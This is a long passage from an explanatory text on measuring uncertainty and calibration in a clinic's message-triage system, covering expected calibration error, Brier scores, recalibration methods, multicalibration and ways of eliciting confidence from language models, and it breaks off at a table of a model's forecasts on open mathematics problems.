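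Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether the system can ask questions. The uncertainty about the tight-chest message is irreducible if the system must classify the message as it stands, but some of it becomes reducible if the system can ask whether the pain spreads to the arm. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an older argument from engineering that modellers use the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

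They also report a 2024 finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that the two estimates are hard to separate in practice. Across many methods, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both rank the cases identically.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities people want. Many users want an "epistemic" figure to measure how much uncertainty would fall after unlimited new data. The formula only estimates that amount, using the model's current beliefs about what the data would be.

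The estimate can be far off. For example, if the clinic has no labelled examples of one kind of message and considers every urgency rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all those rates is 0.72 bits, so the formula gives 0.28 bits as epistemic. But unlimited data would remove the whole bit if none of these messages is urgent, and none of it if exactly half are. In their own simulations, which were about as simple as this example, the estimate was also poor when data were scarce and improved as data accumulated.

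Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects when taking the best available action. For the clinic, that is the smaller of the two average costs from the first section, of passing a message and of flagging it. Counted in false alarms, it is

$$h(p)=\min(19p,\;1-p).$$

This measure is largest at a score of 5%, where it equals 0.95 false alarms, and falls to 0.5 at a score of 50%. Entropy ranks the two scores in the opposite order. The decision-based ranking is more useful for this clinic, since a message at 50% should clearly be flagged, while at 5% flagging and not flagging are equally good choices. The measure still relies on $p$ being right, and they stress that a model's own uncertainty is no substitute for checking its predictions against outside evidence.

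### Using the estimates to rank cases

Defenders of the usual estimates can accept most of this and reply that a clinic needs to know which messages to deal with first, not the exact number of bits, and that a poor measurement can still put cases in a useful order. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the two ideas remain useful for choosing training data, provided people state which definition they mean and what the estimate is for.

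The best evidence for the defence comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues, who are among the critics. They compared choosing which cases to label next by the epistemic score with choosing them by total entropy. In the settings they studied, the epistemic score was usually a worse estimate than total entropy of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but choosing by it produced better models. They suggest that the score tracks how much the next few labels will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more than the eventual reduction in uncertainty when someone is labelling a few cases at a time.

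The evidence supports using uncertainty estimates to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but not dividing the uncertainty into two kinds for that purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues found that aleatoric estimates did about as well as epistemic ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is supposedly an epistemic task, and that epistemic estimates did as well as aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagree. A clinic that only wants to know which messages to give to a nurse may not need to separate the two kinds.

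The defence fails when the models make the same mistake. All 300 messages about the drug have an epistemic score of zero, so they would be labelled last, even though a better model could classify them all correctly. Ranking by total entropy would at least put them near the top.

The clinic can test the ranking on its own data. Staff label the 200 messages with the highest epistemic scores and, separately, 200 chosen at random, retrain the system once with each set, and compare the results on a fresh random sample. If the random set works as well, the score isn't helping. To find mistakes that the ensemble's members share, staff compare average scores with actual frequencies in groups that a nurse thinks might differ (calibration by group, covered in the next section). In the drug example, the model predicts 67% in every age band, but the labelled rates are 100%, 0% and 100%. The ensemble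 could not have revealed that error, but a nurse who suspects that age matters can find it with a few dozen labelled messages.

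## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Comparing average scores with actual frequencies, which exposed the error in the drug example, also tests a system as a whole. This is a test of calibration, and the clinic can run it with a spreadsheet:

1. Set aside labelled messages that nobody used to train or adjust the system.
2. Run the system on them, and record each answer, its confidence and whether it was right.
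3. Group the answers by confidence.
4. In each group, compare the average confidence with the share of right answers.
5. If the two differ, adjust the scores and repeat the test on fresh labelled messages.

The fresh messages are necessary because an adjustment nearly always looks good on the cases used to make it. If staff replace each group's confidence with the share of that group the classifier got right, confidence and accuracy will match perfectly on those cases, even if they don't match on next week's.

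### A test of 1,000 answers

Suppose the test has 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 43% to 57% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 65% to 75% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 87% to 92% | 5 points |

The system is overconfident at every level. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since none of the intervals includes the system's confidence.

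A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal, like these three, mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each group. A point based on five answers looks the same as one based on 500, so it helps to print the counts next to the points.

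Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, or bin. If bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ answers, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right in }B_m-\text{average confidence in }B_m\bigr|.$$

For the table, this is $0.2\times0.10+0.3\times0.10+0.5\times0.05=0.075$, so confidence differs from accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average. The largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, is 0.10.

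Clinic staff should group messages by their predicted probability of being urgent and compare that probability with the share in each group that were urgent. Confidence in the label isn't very informative here because, with a 5% threshold, the system marks a message "urgent" even at a probability of only 6%. The groups should be narrow around 5%, because a group running from 0% to 10% mixes messages the system flags with messages it passes.

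Wrong labels also affect the test. If 4% of the labels are wrong at random, a system that is right 99% of the time at 99% confidence will appear to be right only 95% of the time.

### Bins and sample size

The ECE depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 82% confidence, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 88%, of which 98 are right. It is overconfident by 10 points on the first set and underconfident by 10 on the second. But if all 200 answers go in a single bin from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists two problems with binning, sampling error and this concealment of opposite errors.

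Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer answers, so chance alone can create larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 answers, all at close to 80% confidence. With ten bins of 100 answers, the share of correct answers in each bin will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.03. With 100 bins of ten answers, the ECE will be about 0.10, although the system is the same.

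*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calculates this effect for a version of the measure that averages squared gaps. For a perfectly calibrated system with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected result with $K$ well-filled bins and $n$ cases is about $K/(6n)$. Doubling the number of bins therefore doubles the apparent error, and doubling the number of cases halves it. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias grows as the true error shrinks, and no binning method that always gives a positive number can be unbiased for a perfectly calibrated model.

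Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, tried to reduce the bias by deriving upper limits on it and the number of bins that makes those limits smallest. *V-ECE* (2026) uses one set of cases to find the gaps and another to measure them. For a two-category system, the first set is used to learn whether confidence is too high or too low at each level, and the second to measure the gap in that direction. Chance gaps in the first set tend not to recur in the second, so they no longer inflate the result, but a mistake about the direction makes the estimate too low.

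A clinic can use a simpler method, which estimates the ECE that chance alone would produce. For each answer, a computer draws "right" or "wrong" at random, using the system's confidence as the probability of "right". It calculates the ECE from these draws and repeats the process 1,000 times. For the three-row table, the average is about 0.015, so the measured 0.075 reflects a real fault. If a vendor reported 0.015 from a test of the same size, the clinic could conclude only that the test was too small to find anything wrong. The clinic also shouldn't compare two vendors' figures unless they used the same bins and similar numbers of cases.

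### The Brier score

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $y_i=1$ if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The squaring is what rewards truthful probabilities. If an event's true chance is $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is

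$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p=q$. Without the squaring, forecasters could improve their expected scores by exaggerating. For an event with a 30% chance, the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome is 0.42 for someone who reports 30% and 0.30 for someone who reports 0%.

When a system uses a limited set of confidence levels, the score splits into three parts. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases at level $k$, $p_k$ the confidence there, $o_k$ the observed frequency, and $\bar o$ the frequency over all cases. Then

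$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{overall uncertainty}}.$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific confidence values. For the 1,000 answers, 76% of them right, the Brier score is $0.00625-0.0244+0.1824$, or about 0.164, where the terms are calibration error, discrimination and the uncertainty in the outcomes. Correcting the three confidence levels to 50%, 70% and 90% would remove the calibration error and leave the other two terms unchanged.

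Three ways of scoring the clinic's 10,000 messages show the difference between calibration and discrimination. The table gives the ECE for each, with each score in its own bin. It also gives the AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier for the ECG models, counting ties as half.

| Scores | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every message | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| 6% for every urgent message, 4% for every other | 0.085 | 1.00 | 0.0457 |
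| 48.6% for the 925 flagged messages, 0.55% for the rest | 0 | 0.925 | 0.0281 |

If every message gets the constant 5%, the calibrated but useless score from the first section, a nurse with time for 300 calls would have to choose at random and would reach about 15 urgent patients. The scores of 6% and 4% are badly wrong as probabilities, but if she called the 6% patients first, all 300 calls would be to urgent patients. Staff could correct those scores by changing 6% to 100% and 4% to 0%, but no adjustment could make the constant 5% useful for choosing whom to call, because every message has the same score.

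The Brier score can give only a small penalty to errors that matter for rare events. If the system gives 0% to messages with a true chance of 5%, the added penalty is only $0.05^2$, or 0.0025 per message. At this clinic, the difference between 0% and 5% determines whether a message is flagged, so staff should also check the reliability diagram near their threshold.

### Repairing the scores

Recalibration adjusts a finished system's scores with the help of labelled cases that were not used in training. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve that has two adjustable numbers. If $z$ is the system's raw score, usually the logarithm of the odds, the new probability is

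$$\hat q=\sigma(az+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Software picks the $a$ and $b$ that best fit the labels. Applied to the log-odds of the confidence levels in the three-row table, $a=0.86$ and $b=-0.35$ turn 60%, 80% and 95% into almost exactly 50%, 70% and 90%. (Real data rarely fit this well.)

Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a single adjustable number, the temperature $T$. With two categories, it is Platt scaling with $b=0$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 50%. The best fit to the table is about $T=1.42$, which gives 57%, 73% and 89% and reduces the ECE from 0.075 to 0.028. Temperature scaling can't fully correct the lowest row, because no temperature moves 60% to 50%. It also can't correct a system that scores everything too high, because a score of 50% never changes. Platt scaling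 can, because $b$ shifts all the log-odds together, as the base-rate correction did for the new branch.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose that in four equal groups of messages, ordered from lowest score to highest, 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% were urgent. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns both 25%. The resulting step function can follow almost any rising pattern, including patterns that arose by chance in the sample.

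More flexible methods generally need more labels. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) compares scaling with histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. To reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, scaling needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, provided that some curve of the chosen type can achieve that error. Binning with $B$ bins needs a number proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, an error of 2 percentage points requires about 2,500 labels with scaling and 25,000 with ten bins.

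Isotonic regression also estimates a separate level for each step, so a common rule of thumb is to use it only with more than about 1,000 labels. It can work with fewer. Guo and colleagues recalibrated a classifier of film reviews with 872 labels, and isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling (an ECE of 0.017 compared with 0.018). But the clinic will need more labels than these figures suggest, because only about 50 of every 1,000 random messages are urgent.

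Scaled scores can take any value, so their remaining error can only be estimated by grouping them into bins, which may hide part of it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes fitting a curve first, then sorting its outputs into bins with equal numbers of cases and giving every case in a bin the same score. This makes the remaining error measurable and keeps most of scaling's reduction in the number of labels needed.

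None of these methods adds information about a particular message. With two categories, temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) keep the messages ranked in the same order, and isotonic regression only creates ties. A system that confuses heartburn with heart attacks will still confuse them afterwards, though its confidence will better match how often it is right.

Temperature scaling can change the number of flags, though. It doesn't affect accuracy when the system picks the most likely category, but the clinic flags messages at a fixed 5% threshold. At $T=1.42$, a score of 1.5% becomes 5%, so staff would receive every message that used to score above 1.5%. If the new scores are right, the additional messages meet the threshold staff had already agreed to.

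A method can reorder messages only if it uses more information than the score. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement within an ensemble, the set of models from the last section. It has two adjustable numbers. One is a temperature applied to every member, and the other is a factor that stretches or shrinks each member's distance from the average log-odds.

Suppose two members of an ensemble both give one message 86%, and give another message 73% and 99%, which also averages 86%. Temperature scaling applied to the average gives both messages the same probability. Doubling the members' disagreement leaves the first message at 86% but lowers the second to 65%. In tests on text classification, this method reduced a standard penalty for wrong probabilities by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. It can't help when all the members make the same mistake,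 because they don't disagree.

### How well neural networks are calibrated

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-category tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer design but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165 compared with 0.049.

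Guo and colleagues suggest that the training penalty is the cause, though they don't claim to have proved it. The penalty keeps falling as the network assigns a higher probability to the recorded label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by becoming more confident, and that confidence isn't justified on new cases. In one training run, the penalty on test cases got worse while the test error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

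Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A far more flexible variant, with over 10,000 parameters fitted to 5,000 labels, increased it from 0.165 to 0.255.

Some later models don't fit the common summary of this work, that neural networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image models stayed better calibrated than older ones when the pictures changed. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found newer designs that were underconfident on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

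Recalibration made some of these models worse on unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, so its builders raise the 80% to 90%. Then the pictures get blurrier and accuracy falls to 80%, but the model's scores hardly change. The original scores would now be correct, and the adjusted ones would be 10 points too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern with artificially damaged pictures. At the two most severe levels of damage, every recalibration method they tried left a model called EVA worse calibrated than it was without adjustment. At the highest level, temperature scaling made it worse by 0.034.

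The ImageNet results didn't carry over to medicine either. On four sets of medical images, from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans, the models' calibration generally got worse as their error rate rose, as in older studies. The simple temperature methods were the most reliable on these images, though more complex methods had done best on ImageNet. The researchers didn't separate the effects of model design, training data and training method, so they can't say why the newer models were underconfident. The clinic should measure its own system's calibration, since the published results don't even agree on whether models are overconfident or underconfident.

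Language models used as classifiers need the same test. Users often put a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that adding examples generally raised accuracy but had an erratic effect on calibration, sometimes making it worse.

Their remedy uses the examples as a small test set. The language model predicts each example's label before seeing that label, and a separate small program uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate the chance that the next answer is right. They trained this program on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. It reduced the average ECE from 0.183 to 0.061 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 0.122 to 0.045 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. Even after these large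 improvements, confidence was still off by about 5 percentage points on average. The method works on the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels. The next section covers confidence that a model states in words.

### What an average hides

A system can be perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group within it. Suppose the clinic's system gives 500 answers at 90% confidence and 450 of them are right, so its overall accuracy matches its confidence. Of the 400 answers about adults, 380 (95%) are right, but of the 100 about children, only 70 (70%) are. A parent who relies on the 90% figure faces a 30% risk of a wrong answer, three times the 10% it implies.

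Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, including groups that overlap, such as children, Spanish speakers and patients who write at night. For every group $G$ on the list and every score $v$ that the system gives to enough of its members, the true frequency must be within some tolerance $\alpha$ of the score:

$$\bigl|P(y=1\mid \text{score}=v,\;x\in G)-v\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

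Software can bring every gap within $\alpha$ by repeated correction, much as in Roth and Tolbert's procedure for reconciling two models. It finds a group and a score where the gap is larger than $\alpha$, moves those scores to the observed frequency, and searches again, because a correction for children may widen the gap for night-time messages. As in their procedure, the search eventually ends because each correction lowers the average squared error. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the order in which messages rank, because it uses group membership as well as the score.

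Multicalibration requires many labelled messages. To measure a frequency to within 5 points either way, staff may need up to 385 of them, or up to 3,850 to check ten score levels among messages about children. The clinic receives about 400 such messages a week, so staff would have to label every one for nearly ten weeks, and longer in practice because most scores will be close to zero and the higher levels will fill slowly. Adding another large group to the list takes much less extra labelling, since each labelled message counts towards every group it belongs to. Small groups and strict tolerances add the most work. Multicalibration also protects only the groups that somebody has listed and that the software can recognise from the message.

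Calibration within groups generally conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that error rates should be the same for each group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this in 2016. If two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot have both the same average for the two groups' positive cases and the same average for their negative cases.

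An example with a cut-off shows the conflict. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 messages from younger patients and 1,000 from older ones, and every message scores either 10% or 50%. Both scores exactly match the actual rates within each age group.

| | Scored 10% | Scored 50% | Urgent messages | Urgent messages scored 50% | Non-urgent messages scored 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 900 | 100 | 140 | 50 (36%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |
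| Older patients | 600 | 400 | 260 | 200 (77%) | 200 of 740 (27%) |

If nurses have time to phone only the patients scored 50%, they will reach 77% of the urgent older patients but only 36% of the urgent younger ones. They could make the two figures equal by also phoning some younger patients scored 10%, but those patients would be at lower risk than some of the older patients they leave out. More accurate predictions would ease this conflict. Until then, the clinic has to choose between reaching the same share of urgent patients in each age group and using the same risk cutoff for both.

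### Calibration far from the data

Calibration on test data is evidence only about cases like those in the test. Two systems could give identical scores to all 10,000 test messages but different scores to messages in a language the test didn't include. Their test ECEs and Brier scores would be the same, so the clinic couldn't use either measure to decide which system to trust with messages in that language.

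Even when a test includes a few unusual cases, they hardly affect the ECE. If 50 of 10,000 test messages are unusual, and the system classifies them with 99% confidence but gets only half right, they add at most about 0.0025 to the ECE.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) examined this in *Calibrated and uncertain?* using artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. They scattered points from two categories around a centre, more sparsely farther out, and trained six methods on up to 10,000 of them. Four methods used neural networks, including an ensemble, and two used other statistical models. All six were reasonably well calibrated for most of the test points.

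In the tails, where data points were scarce, calibration depended on luck. In one dataset, the networks' estimates were first too low and then too high. In another, they matched the true probabilities almost exactly, because those probabilities happened to follow the networks' extrapolation. The two statistical models moved towards 50% in the tails of both datasets. Their estimates were more cautious but also miscalibrated, since the true probability there wasn't 50%.

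The researchers then tested points many times farther out than nearly all the training data. The networks mostly gave one category a probability close to 100% and estimated almost no uncertainty about it. This happened because, in networks with their standard design, the log-odds change linearly with distance once a point is far enough from the data. The log-odds therefore grow without limit in either direction, and the probability approaches 0% or 100%. A different design helped only sometimes.

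In another dataset, the two categories were statistically identical, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, three of the four network methods gave probabilities that varied greatly with the training settings and with the direction from the centre. The fourth gave 50% under some settings, but with almost no estimated uncertainty, so a user could not have recognised the points as unfamiliar.

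Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three simple datasets and a handful of methods. Patient messages are much more complicated than points on a plane, and the clinic's system might behave better or worse. But recalibrating on ordinary messages gives no protection against misleading scores on rare ones, because software chooses the temperature to suit cases that are mostly close to the training data. To learn whether the scores match accuracy on rare messages, staff have to find and label those messages and draw a separate reliability diagram for them.

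## Asking a language model how sure it is

A purpose-built classifier calculates a score for every message, but a language model writes text. A clinic that uses a language model as a classifier must therefore choose how to get a confidence figure from it. The clinic can read the probabilities the model used to generate the text, ask the model for a number, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or train a small program on the model's internal calculations. These methods can give quite different figures for the same message.

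### Four ways to get a confidence figure

| Method | What the clinic needs | Model calls for 10,000 messages | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A vendor that releases them | 10,000 | Nearly 100% once the model has reasoned its way to an answer |
| Stated number | Any model | 10,000 | Clusters on a few high values and shifts with the wording |
| Agreement among ten answers | Any model, with randomness switched on | 100,000 | High agreement on a learned error |
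| Probe | The model's internal values and labelled cases | 10,000, plus training | Unreliable on cases unlike its training data |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The clinic instructs the model to reply with only A for "urgent" or B for "not urgent", then reads the probabilities of the two letters. If A has 0.60, B has 0.15 and other tokens share the rest, the clinic rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives "urgent" a confidence of 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

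This only works if the model answers straight away. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that if a model first writes out its reasoning and concludes that the answer is C, the next token is almost certain to be C. That token's probability then mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion. They also couldn't get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3.

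Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a variant called P(True) in 2022. The user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true".

Asking for a number is simpler. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells it that 25 means a random guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities.

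The confidence number a model states is text it generates, and it doesn't simply report the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions on a model's internal state at the point that produces the first token of the answer. These interventions did not change the confidence the model later stated, which seemed to come from a separate evaluation after the answer.

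The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% cutoff. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most benchmarks use a single wording. A clinic that changes its prompt therefore has to repeat its calibration test.

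To measure agreement, the clinic sends the model the same message several times and counts how often the most common answer appears. The software has to group answers by meaning, so that "Urgent" and "She should be seen today" count as the same answer.

A probe is a small formula that predicts from the model's internal values whether its answer is right. The clinic runs the model on labelled messages, records which answers were right, and saves a list of internal numbers $\mathbf t$ for each message. It then fits a list of weights $\mathbf v$ so that

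$$\text{confidence}=\sigma(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t)$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The attraction is that the internal values can carry information about truth that the model's text doesn't express. But vendors of closed models rarely release these values, so in practice the clinic would need a model that it can run itself.

### When eight of ten answers agree

Suppose a patient writes that her urine has turned orange since she started the antibiotic rifampicin. The clinic sends the message to a language model ten times, and eight of the answers are "urgent".

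Eight "urgent" answers out of ten are evidence about how the model would answer if the clinic kept asking. The interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the model would probably answer "urgent" more often than not. With 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

The 80% measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, not the chance that the message is urgent. Rifampicin commonly turns urine orange, and the colour itself is harmless. If most of the model's training text describes orange urine as a sign of illness, the model may make the same mistake each time. Suppose 50 patients a year send this message and one of them needs urgent care. The answer "urgent" would have 80% agreement for every patient but be correct for only 2% of them. Asking a hundred times instead of ten would measure the agreement more precisely but add no information about the patient.

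Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement. If five answers are "urgent" and five are "not urgent", the model has no settled answer and a nurse should probably read the message. High agreement could mean that the model learned the right answer or that it learned an error, and the ten answers look the same in both cases.

Ten answers are also too few for the clinic's 5% threshold. If a model would answer "urgent" 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none of ten answers will be "urgent". Token probabilities and stated numbers can at least represent both 1% and 5%, although they may be inaccurate.

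Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often high agreement among a model's repeated answers goes with a wrong answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times per question, producing 265,000 answers. On the four-option science questions, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and agreed with itself less often. When participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

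On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, usually two or three people using their own prompts. Some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list, which a clinic can test for by swapping A and B. These are older models and the questions were very hard, so 48% isn't an estimate for patient messages. But easier questions can produce the same kind of error. When Meyer and colleagues used 100 trivia questions, one model got nine wrong, and on four of those all three extra samples supported the wrong answer.

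### Comparing the methods

Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated numbers were better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement beat stated numbers. It finds that which method looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

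In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models. Agreement with three extra samples had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790. But three samples allow only four levels of agreement, so many answers tie, and agreement might have scored higher with more samples. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 science questions and found that none was clearly best. The software also failed to read a stated confidence for 11 of the 50 questions.

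For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated numbers and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated, with stated numbers often slightly ahead. Stated numbers can be much less reliable for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the spread of their token probabilities better predicts which answers are right.

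A clinic should therefore try two or three methods on its own labelled messages. Asking the model to state how sure it is as a number is a sensible first choice, since it costs little and works with any vendor.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*Confidence Bench* (July 2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 models. Its 200 multiple-choice questions ask about objects moving in space, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The first author wrote the questions and kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. Each model answered every question three times.

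The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This is a strange baseline because the guesser always states low confidence, so each wrong answer adds little to the score. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would have got by always stating its own average accuracy $\bar o$. That score is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, shown in the last column below.

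| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it had always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

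By this comparison, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was somewhat informative, even though the model scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by giving the same number every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better that way, because it mostly stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. Accuracy explained more of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's good score than of Claude Opus 4.6's.

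Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models weren't always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent. The human volunteer was one person with internet access and one minute per question, so this result doesn't represent people in general. The benchmark also treats a refusal as a guess at 25%, and most refusals on the book questions were about copyright, so some scores partly reflect copyright policy.

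Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. Their confidence was too high on difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, and mostly too low on easier science and reading questions.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supply the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points between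 the two margins, but the stated probability rose by only 46.

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, which therefore changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. A clinic that tests its model mainly on routine messages could therefore find it well calibrated, or even underconfident, although it is overconfident on difficult ones.

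Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. They also rounded to a multiple of 5% less often, in 61.1% of their answers compared with 91.4% for the others.

### Forecasts of success on open problems

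In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much more recent model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on work at the edge of its ability. In August 2026 they had it list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It stated a probability for each and then attempted them all.

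The researchers removed 13 problems, mainly because someone had already solved them or their statements turned out to be faulty. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. A proof-checking program verified the nine solutions, although a few of the formal proofs assume geometric facts.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
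| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

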